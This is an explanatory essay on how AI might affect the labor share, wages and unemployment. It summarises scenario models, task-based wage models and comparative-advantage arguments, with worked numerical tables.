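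*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) argues that new work pays a premium because it requires expertise that few people have yet. An MIT Stone Center piece with the same title adds that governments can encourage such work, as the US did by building factories during the Second World War. The premium depends on scarcity, so it would be small or brief if an AI system could acquire the expertise as soon as people do and developers could then copy the system.

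To end the creation of human work, AI would have to do nearly all new tasks, including physical ones, more cheaply than people from the moment the tasks appear, and customers would have to accept this. It could happen even if inventors kept having ideas. The AI would have to learn unfamiliar jobs without examples from people who had done them first, and there would have to be enough compute to run it for less than human labor costs. Such AI might also weaken the self-correction that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, because researchers who improve a general system automate many tasks at once, whether or not the wages for each task have fallen.

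The labor share could fall a long way before that point. If new tasks replace 2% of all tasks every year, and people do each new task for 30 years before machines take it over, people do 60% of the tasks at any time. If AI shortens the 30 years to five, people do only 10%, even though new tasks appear as fast as before. Counts of new job titles would miss much of this change. They would also miss any new task that went straight to machines, which Autor and colleagues acknowledge they cannot measure.

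## How far could the labor share fall by 2030?

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three paths for the US economy, in which AI lowers the labor share by 0.6, 4 or 15 percentage points by 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. Earlier forecasts mostly concerned productivity and left open who would receive the gains.

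### Two estimates from 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percentage point a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and arrived at about 0.7 points a year:

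productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × fraction of these where AI pays off × labor cost saved × labor's share of cost

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Fraction of these where AI pays off | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

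The largest difference is in how much work AI can affect. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that rated individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel prefer one that rated the abilities jobs require. The abilities study gives a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. Their change to the second input is more convincing. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the costs of the time, so applying it to a decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper in that time. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the fraction rises to about 50%. To estimate the saving, they also use a study of programmers, who gained more from AI than the workers in Acemoglu's two studies.

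*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, falls mostly in between, at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. Acemoglu has since joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in an open letter on AI. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), they called for research and guardrails ahead of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

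The formula doesn't distinguish between replacing a worker and helping one, a limitation that better inputs can't fix. A 40% saving adds the same amount to productivity in both cases, but only replacement turns the worker's pay into income for the machine's owner.

### From AI capability to unemployment

Korinek and colleagues use a task-based model that keeps track of this difference. They start from a labor share of 60% and treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The model then works in five steps:

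1. AI does a certain fraction of human work, which equals the share of tasks within its reach times how often people actually use it for them. For mid-2026, they put this at 14% × 10%, or 1.4%.
2. AI makes each piece of this work cheaper, either by doing it alone or by helping a worker. In two of the scenarios, some new human tasks also appear.
3. All of this happens in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. As output grows, demand rises for everyone else, such as electricians and cooks.
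4. Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly. Each year it closes half the gap to the level at which everyone there would have work, and in the meantime firms lay people off.
5. Those people look for new jobs, but switching is hard. In normal times, searching in the other group of occupations is 17% as effective as searching in one's own. In the extreme scenario it is only 4% as effective.

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of what employers paid people to do in 2024, and nine tenths of that without a worker. This alone would cut the labor share from 60% to about 44%. But the automated work also becomes about 55% cheaper, and because tasks are complements, customers don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price. Spending shifts toward work that people still do, which brings the labor share back up to 49%. However, demand for computers and other capital grows faster than supply. The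 return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, which makes machine work more expensive and lowers the labor share to 45%.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
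| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the substantial scenario is fast by historical standards. Korinek and colleagues note that the labor share falls four points in four years, only slightly less than it fell in the US over the four decades after 1980. They start from 60%, a conventional value that is higher than recent official figures.

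The estimate that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed depends heavily on step 4. If pay adjusted at once, it would fall by 42% and unemployment among these workers would be 2.6%. If pay hardly adjusted, their unemployment would reach 24%.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. One way to judge them is by how quickly AI use would have to grow from 1.4% of human work, a figure they consider conservative. In three and a half years, it would have to roughly triple in the modest scenario, grow almost ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. Anthropic's companion to the paper, *What will our economic future look like?*, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed a draft saw that scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understates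 what is already visible.

The extreme scenario isn't an upper limit, though. It leaves out robots that could do physical work, and AI-driven research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound.

### What the public expects

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Other questions covered how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. They then ran the answers through the model, rather than asking people to forecast GDP or wages, which few could do.

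The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. The outcomes are close to those in the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and a labor share of 57.2%. Half of the respondents who answered every question gave answers that imply a labor share between 55% and 59%. Respondents disagree widely on some points. For example, 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will.

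These results may overstate what people expect for their own jobs. Answers about the eight tasks from workers in cognitive occupations imply that AI will be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. Asked about their own hours, the same workers gave a median answer of 27%, slightly below the figure in the modest scenario. They may underestimate how much of their own work AI will be able to do, or the eight tasks may be a poor sample of what people do at work.

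### Would workers need compensation?

Suppose the economy would produce 100 in 2030 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario it produces 132. Workers get 45% of this, or about 60 (0.45 × 132 ≈ 60), so their total income barely changes. Nearly all of the gain goes to capital owners, whose income rises from 40 to about 72.

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how far the labor share can fall before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. If AI raises annual growth from 2% to 5%, the share can fall from 60% to 45% after ten years. With 10% growth, it can fall to 28%. Tabarrok also considers a drop to 22.9% at 10% growth, in which case a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up workers' total shortfall.

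Within the total, a large share of income shifts from cognitive occupations to other workers. Without AI, cognitive occupations would earn about 37 of the 60. In the extreme scenario they earn about 26, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive occupations lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off, but Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for compensating people on this scale for technological change.

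Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this too pessimistic and gives three reasons:

- Much of the adjustment can happen without anyone losing a job, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. He admits that this would not help much by 2030.
- Governments could tax consumption instead of labor. With a labor share of 45%, each dollar shifted saves workers about 55 cents.
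- Governments have found large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain once paid slaveowners about 5% of GDP in compensation for abolition.

The precedents are limited because one was temporary and the other was a single payment, whereas displaced workers might need 9% of GDP every year. Tabarrok also extended the three scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to labor. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. In the extreme scenario, total labor income holds up because pay rises in occupations that AI doesn't affect, and capable robots could end those pay increases.

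The near-perfect balance in labor income is also partly a coincidence. It depends on how much more capital people supply when its rental price rises. Korinek and colleagues assume 3% more capital for every 1% increase in the price. They chose a fairly high value because investors around the world can finance data centers and build them in a year or two. The next table shows the extreme scenario with different values. Its last row is the labor share multiplied by GDP.

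| Extra capital for a 1% higher rental price | 1% | 3% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +30.1% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | about −17% | about 0 | about +17% |

The last column matches Caselli and Manning's result that the average wage must rise when the cost of capital stays the same. The first column shows how bad the outcome can be when chips and power stations are slow to arrive. Slower progress combined with heavy automation could make it even harder to compensate people for lost income. If capability and adoption match the substantial scenario, but capital is scarce, no new tasks appear and AI does 90% of its work without people, GDP rises by only 7.2%. Protecting the income of cognitive occupations would use up 84% of that gain.

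### The same forecast as a loss of influence

In the extreme scenario, the share of national income that people earn by working drops from three fifths to less than half. That is a large change by the standard of Kulveit and colleagues, who care about how much of the economy depends on people. Tabarrok asks instead whether workers earn as much as they would have without AI, and by that standard the scenario is mild for workers as a group.

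The two standards require very different transfers. In Tabarrok's case with 10% growth, the transfer of 5.3% of GDP fully compensates workers but raises their share of national income only to 28%. Restoring that share to 60% would take 37% of GDP, and workers would still depend on the government. How much influence people keep through the remaining income depends on who owns the capital.

In the extreme scenario, the whole fall in the labor share comes from cognitive occupations. Their share of national income drops from about 37% to 20%, while other workers' share rises slightly. Cognitive occupations include managers and most professionals, so AI would probably take over many business decisions. Korinek and colleagues don't model who makes those decisions.

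### Evidence from 2026

The US labor market at the end of 2026 shows no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But hiring was weak. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs that month, and the economy lost 6,000. Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

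Unemployment can also fall because people stop looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by a million over the year. One economist whom Carbonaro quotes points to an aging workforce and lower immigration. If AI did push people out of the labor force, the unemployment rate would not count them, but in Korinek and colleagues' model every displaced worker keeps looking for work.

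Hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so real hourly earnings fell. AI is not an obvious cause. Some of the largest job losses in November were in leisure and hospitality and in transportation and warehousing, where most work is physical, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing grow. Employment in insurance, which is mostly office work, has fallen for 13 months in a row, but one industry is weak evidence of an AI effect.

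Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations. But all three scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026 and hardly differ before the end of 2027, so low unemployment in 2026 is as compatible with the extreme scenario as with the modest one.

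## What happens to wages if AI can do every task?

Wages need not fall to zero when machines can do every task, because an employer who replaces a worker has to pay for a machine. But wages could fall well below today's level. Caselli and Manning's reassuring theorem about the average wage doesn't cover this case. Two of the most detailed models that do cover it seem to contradict each other. Wages collapse in one, while in the other workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Much of the disagreement depends on how "before AGI" is defined.

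### Does the difficulty of human work have a limit?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. These tasks are elements of work, much smaller than the tasks in job descriptions. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and answering questions. They argue that new jobs only recombine such elements. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define a goal, write a text, read the result and decide whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI. In this model, the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo count on therefore don't protect workers once machines can do the elements.

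At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially as computing improves. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some always remain for people. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually do every task.

A small example shows what happens to wages on the way. Suppose every worker and every machine produces one unit of any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the simulations by Korinek and Suh. If *a* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do and *k* is the number of machines per worker, their equations become:

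output per worker = 1 ÷ [a² ÷ k + (1 − a)²]

wage = (1 − a)² × (output per worker)²

These formulas hold until the wage falls to 1, which is what a worker produces without machines. From then on, workers and machines are interchangeable and earn the same.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker, 10 machines each | Wage, 10 machines each | Wage, 100 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
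| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first the productivity effect outweighs displacement, and the wage rises. It later collapses, before automation is complete, because workers crowd into so few remaining tasks that they are no longer scarce. With ten machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks and is back at 1 when they can do 91%.

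With a hundred machines per worker, the wage peaks later and much higher. But full automation brings it back to 1 however many machines there are.

If task complexity has no limit, wages depend on what *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) calls a race between automation and capital accumulation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the number of machines can grow by up to 18% a year in the long run. The next table applies their formulas to different speeds of automation.

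| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% | approaches 0% |
| 20% | none, after a collapse | 18% | approaches 0% |

The third row is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. Wages there grow by 12% a year forever, yet the labor share vanishes because output grows even faster. (The paper gives 100% as the limit of the labor share in this case, which must be a slip, since wages can't grow more slowly than output and still absorb all of it.)

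The 18% limit is generous because it assumes that a machine produces half its own value every year and that people invest 56% of output. If people invested 25%, the number of machines could grow by only 2.5% a year, and wages would collapse whenever automation took over more than 2.5% of the remaining tasks a year.

### The chart in the disempowerment paper

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

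- **Business as usual.** Complexity has no limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages grow by about 2% a year.
- **Baseline AGI.** Complexity has a limit, and machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse before that date.
- **Aggressive AGI.** The same happens within five years, with a collapse after about three.
- **Bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine, when people have built enough machines to make labor scarce once more.

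"Gradual Disempowerment" includes only one chart, which follows the baseline AGI scenario. Its caption calls it "a simplified model of a potential future trajectory", which is fair, but the chart doesn't show that wages recover in one of the other scenarios and never fall in another.

It is hard to say which assumption about complexity is right. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* first raises the hope that people could keep moving to ever more complex work, then reports the economist Phil Trammell's objection that firms have a reason to automate any task as long as people earn high wages for it. Korinek and Suh leave out this incentive, because in their model automation advances at a fixed pace whatever workers earn. Unlimited complexity may therefore protect wages less than the business-as-usual scenario suggests.

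The chart also leaves out how society might respond. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society might reserve for humans even if machines could do them. Enough such jobs would keep wages growing. A government could also slow automation. In one simulation, it starts doing so in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, and wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

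Other omissions make the chart too optimistic. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and the resource's owners receive 10% of income, labor stops being scarce even under business as usual. Wages peak after about ten years, and by year 25 a worker's labor is worth no more than a machine's.

In this model, wages collapse without making people poor, because a single representative household owns all the machines. In the baseline AGI scenario, the final wage is about 64% below the starting wage, but the household's income ends up growing by 18% a year. The model does not establish whether real households would own the machines.

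Kulveit and colleagues could defend their choice by saying that their argument assumes AI can replace people in nearly all work. But the collapse then follows from that assumption, so the chart illustrates the collapse without providing evidence for it.

### When compute can do all the work

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) starts from the end point of the baseline AGI scenario. He treats AGI as a set of recipes for turning compute into any kind of work. He assumes that each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly very large, amount of compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy that computers need to control machines.

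He divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work.** Output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work also grows without limit, or if the value of one more unit of it does. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science.
- **Supplementary work.** Output can grow without limit while both the amount of this work and the value of one more unit stay bounded. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

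People would notice if supplementary work disappeared, and might miss it badly, but the economy could keep growing without more of it. Growth does require ever more bottleneck work, which a limited number of people can't supply, so its price would rise until using compute became worthwhile. Firms therefore eventually automate all bottleneck work, although Restrepo has to explain why comparative advantage doesn't leave some of it to people.

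Suppose an economy consists of 100 workers who fill orders. Each order takes one hour of planning and one hour of delivery, and each worker has one hour a day to spend on either task. AGI can do an hour's worth of planning with 2 units of compute and an hour's worth of delivery with 8.

| What machines can do | Compute | Orders per day | Wage, in orders | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
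| Planning | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Planning and delivery | 1,000 | 180 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Planning and delivery | 10,000 | 1,080 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Planning and delivery | 100,000 | 10,080 | 0.8 | 0.8% |

When machines can only plan, all 100 workers make deliveries, and further compute is useless without further workers. Most of the 1,000 units stand idle, so they earn nothing. Once machines can deliver too, an order costs 10 units of compute, and a worker who makes a delivery saves 8 of them. People then add to output what the same amount of extra compute would add:

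orders = (compute + 8 × workers) ÷ 10

This is what Restrepo means by output becoming additive in compute and labor. He proves it for any production function with constant returns to scale, including those in which people and machines previously made each other more productive.

Each unit of compute yields a tenth of an order, so a worker who saves 8 units earns a wage of 0.8 orders. An employer who had to pay more would use a machine instead, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling lower. A tenfold increase in compute doesn't change the wage, because machines can now expand planning and delivery together, so each added unit still yields a tenth of an order. Workers as a group still earn 80 orders a day while total output grows without limit, so the labor share approaches zero.

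The cost of compute also limits wages in jobs that AI never takes over. If a supplementary job paid more than the cost of the compute needed to automate it, firms would automate it. A hotel receptionist might keep the job forever, but at a wage below that cost. In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace athletes at all, since spectators care about human struggle. They also show that such exceptions make little difference to growth, which only requires AI to do enough kinds of work for output to expand without limit.

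Wages can still rise if AI also does research. In an extension of his model, Restrepo lets compute improve technology, which makes every unit of compute and every hour of human work more productive. If technology improves by 10% a year and compute grows by 20%, wages grow by about 10% and output by about 30%. Korinek and Suh find that automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse, possibly along with explosive economic growth. In both cases, people earn more from their work while labor's share of income falls.

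### A zone without AGI

Restrepo argues that total wages don't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always return to the old way of producing things. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI, then with constant returns to scale they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce produced before. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages. A competitive economy already arranges production so that no such move can increase total output, so their wages must be at least as large as what they could produce in the zone.

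In the example, a worker in the zone would spend half the time planning and half delivering, and fill 0.5 orders a day. The same worker earns the equivalent of 0.8 orders a day outside the zone, so nobody has a reason to move into it. The result applies to workers as a group, and people whose skills turn out to be cheap to replicate could still lose.

The argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that AI firms also want. Suppose a worker there grows food worth $30,000 a year on land that rents for $5,000, and so keeps $25,000. If data centers and solar farms push the rent to $20,000, the worker keeps only $10,000, and employers outside the zone no longer have to offer more than that. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition for resources.

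Restrepo acknowledges the problem and gives two replies. The first is that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit how far wages could fall. The second is that even if it didn't, total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land. In the example, the landlord gains the $15,000 that the worker loses. But a worker who owns no land would still be worse off, and this reply depends on landowners keeping their property, which Duvenaud doubts they could do forever.

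Thompson and colleagues are skeptical of constant returns more generally. Rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter what AI can do. Consumers also shift their spending toward things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they grow richer, so doubling all work might not double its value to them.

### Wages compared with what?

The two models differ less than their conclusions do. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is exactly what a worker would produce without any machines, so it satisfies Restrepo's guarantee. They describe a wage collapse because they start from an economy like today's, in which machines already do about 60% of tasks and make the remaining human work valuable, whereas Restrepo compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that uses no compute.

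In the order economy, AGI raises the wage from 0.5 to 0.8 if machines could do nothing before, but lowers it from 1.0 to 0.8 if they could already plan. Thompson and colleagues object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from a transition that starts with today's partial automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. For people deciding in 2026 whether to welcome AGI, the relevant comparison is with today's partly automated economy, and Restrepo's theorem doesn't settle whether wages would rise or fall from there.

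The path of wages also depends on whether recipes or compute arrive first, and Restrepo distinguishes two extreme cases. If compute is plentiful but recipes are missing, firms automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how. Workers earn a premium for the tasks machines can't do yet, and lose it suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. If the recipes exist but compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly. In the order economy, workers' earnings would then rise from 0.5 to 0.8 without ever reaching 1.0. Korinek and Suh's main model resembles the case of missing recipes, because its machines go from being unable to do a task to doing it as well as a person in a single step.

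Their models also differ in how much capital it takes to replace a worker. Korinek and Suh assume that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive in every task both can do. Restrepo allows replicating a worker to require any amount of compute. If replacing an electrician took a data center, the electrician would earn as much as the data center. The final wage therefore depends on how expensive people are to replicate, which neither model can predict.

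### How much machine compute would it take?

Restrepo derives an upper limit for the labor share in an economy with AGI:

labor share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Human compute is the amount of compute needed to replicate everybody's work. As a rough guide, he uses estimates that a brain can do 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which comes to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 for eight billion brains. He puts the capacity of all machines at 10^21. With these figures, the limit is above 99.99%, which is too high to constrain anything. It falls to one half when machine compute equals human compute. For that to happen, machine compute would have to grow 80,000-fold at the low estimate for the brain and 8-million-fold at the high one.

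Restrepo's machine figure is out of date because it rests on an estimate from early 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the total is about 3.4 × 10^22, or 34 times Restrepo's figure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the 17.1 million describes the start of 2026, the total at that rate would be about 9 × 10^22 by the end of the year.

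| Estimate of machine compute | Operations a second | Growth needed, low brain estimate | Growth needed, high brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's figure | 10^21 | 80,000-fold | 8,000,000-fold |
| AI Index 2026 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 2,400-fold | 240,000-fold |
| End of 2026, extrapolated | 9 × 10^22 | 900-fold | 90,000-fold |

At 2.6-fold growth a year, the last row would take about 7 years with the low estimate and 12 with the high one.

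These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts each chip at its theoretical peak speed for low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic, includes chips that may not be running yet, and leaves out ordinary computers. But these errors are small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about the brain.

More importantly, AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a person's job. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Machine compute at the end of 2026 comes to about 10^13 operations a second per person. If that were enough for AI to do an average person's work, the limit would already be one half. But some jobs might take far more compute than a brain uses, in which case the limit would fall later than the table suggests.

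Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Specialized AI chips have improved for longer but face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, ten times as much compute costs ten times as much, and automation that is technically possible may remain unprofitable for a long time. There was little sign of such a slowdown in 2026, when the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Still, a 900-fold increase would require that pace to last well into the 2030s.

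### Would anyone miss the workers?

Restrepo ends his chapter by saying that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. The chapter takes its title from this idea.

In the order economy, when machines can only plan, a strike by half of the workers cuts output by half, and a general strike stops it altogether. When machines can do everything and there are 100,000 units of compute, a general strike reduces output only from 10,080 orders to 10,000. This 0.8% loss equals the labor share, because workers contribute exactly what they earn once output is additive. In today's economy, workers contribute much more than they earn because most machines are useless without them, so a labor share of 50% or 60% understates how much the economy depends on people.

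The wage of 0.8 orders also depends on a competitive market that pays workers what they contribute. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become rich enough to dominate politics, and that workers might then receive less than the market wage or need transfers to live.

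## Does comparative advantage protect human workers?

People can gain from trading with the owners of AI even if AI does everything better than they do. This follows from comparative advantage, a result that David Ricardo published in 1817 and that economists use to answer fears about AI. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs*, argues that these fears come from confusing being better at a task with having a lower opportunity cost. Ricardo's result is correct, but it puts no lower limit on wages.

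### Ten people and a server

Suppose each of ten people can draw one building plan or translate four letters a day, while an AI server can draw 20 plans or translate 20 letters. The server is 20 times as productive as a person at drawing plans and five times as productive at translating. But a person gives up four translations to draw one plan, while the server gives up only one. The server therefore has a comparative advantage in drawing plans, and people have one in translating.

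If the two sides don't trade, each might spend half its time on each task. If they trade, the people can make 40 translations, the server can make 20 plans, and they can exchange 20 translations for 10 plans.

| | People get | The server's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 5 plans, 20 translations | 10 plans, 10 translations |
| With trade | 10 plans, 20 translations | 10 plans, 20 translations |

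Ricardo showed that trade can produce such gains whenever opportunity costs differ. The rate of exchange determines how the two sides divide them. Here a plan trades for two translations, but any rate between one and four would leave neither side worse off. At four translations per plan, the people would get five plans for their 20 translations, no more than they could draw themselves.

The calculation doesn't include the cost of living. A worker in this example earns four translations a day whether rent costs one translation or six. The gains are also relative to having no dealings with the owners of AI. Before AI, workers dealt with the owners of land and factories, who needed them. If those owners switch to AI, workers can end up worse off than before, yet still better off than if they had no dealings with the owners of AI. Ricardo himself came to think that machinery could be "injurious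 to the labouring class". Maxwell Tabarrok quotes this line in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) before arguing the opposite.

### A very large partner

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that some tasks will always belong to people. In the example, people do all the translating only because there is a single server. With 1,000 servers, full specialization would produce 20,000 plans and 40 translations a day. Hardly anyone would want that combination, so many servers would switch to translating. Since each server gives up one plan per translation, the price of a plan would settle at one translation.

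Restrepo explains why his model, in which AI ends up doing all bottleneck work, doesn't contradict Ricardo. With two countries and two goods, trade theory requires only that at least one country specialize. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI would be that country in Restrepo's model.

People gain from this, because each still makes four translations a day and a translation now buys a whole plan instead of half of one. But the labor share collapses: with one server, people earned half of all income, and now their 40 translations are only 0.2% of total output.

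As in Restrepo's model, the cost of AI caps the wage. A person who translates four letters does work that would take a server a fifth of a day, so the wage for it can't exceed a fifth of the server's daily rent. Whether this is a good wage depends on what else people could do with the server.

### Compute has other uses

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) gives the most developed version of the argument that comparative advantage can protect human workers. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but points out that AI needs compute and people don't. Compute is finite at any moment, however much there is, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

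In Smith's example, some compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value than using it for engineering, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient. People keep the work where using AI is least worthwhile. Smith adds that if AI made society very rich, customers might be willing to pay a human doctor $2,000.

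The example depends on engineering staying that valuable. Suppose more compute becomes available and the most useful engineering projects are finished, so the compute for an appointment costs only $700. The patient then gains $300 by choosing the AI, which is more than a free appointment with the human doctor would be worth. The doctor would have to find other work, because a patient can't replace one excellent appointment with five mediocre ones. Comparative advantage protects people best when their output differs from AI's in quantity but not quality, as with the translations.

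Readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that no amount of abundance matters, because a richer society also wants more from AI, and its opportunity cost rises "without limit". This is plausible for the total value of what AI does. But the limit on the wage also depends on how much compute an hour of human work takes:

highest wage = price of a unit of compute × units needed to replicate an hour of work

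Smith's reply concerns the price of compute, but technical progress can reduce the amount needed. If the price doubles while better software cuts the amount to a hundredth, the highest wage still falls by 98%.

### From $30 to 3 cents

The market price of AI reflects its opportunity cost, since a buyer has to outbid everyone else who could use the same chips. That price is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a September 2026 report that found the cost of a given level of AI performance in math, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $30 an hour in compute would cost $3 after about 11 months and 3 cents after about two years and eight months. The cost of having AI do whole jobs may not follow the same trend as the cost of solving benchmark problems.

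The next table follows a worker who earns the highest possible wage for eight hours a day. Each day the worker needs $60 worth of things that AI can produce, which get cheaper as compute does, and $20 worth of land and energy, which don't.

| Compute to replicate an hour of work | Highest daily wage | Necessities AI can produce | Land and energy | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $240 | $60 | $20 | $160 |
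| $3 | $24 | $6 | $20 | −$2 |
| 3 cents | $0.24 | $0.06 | $20 | −$19.82 |

Without the land and energy, the worker could buy four times the necessities in every row. The harm comes from necessities that don't get cheaper, as in the scenario Duvenaud describes.

Some critics go further and argue that comparative advantage disappears if developers can copy AI without limit, because nobody would then have to choose between two uses for it. David Deming, a Harvard economist who makes much the same case as Smith, names Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR, as his friendly adversary on this question. Copies still need chips and electricity, so the opportunity cost never reaches zero, but this makes little difference to the worker in the last row.

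### When land is scarce

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that scarce inputs could make wages too low to live on. He puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Comparative advantage doesn't reassure him, because people can always find work if they accept a low enough wage, and his concern is how much that work will pay.

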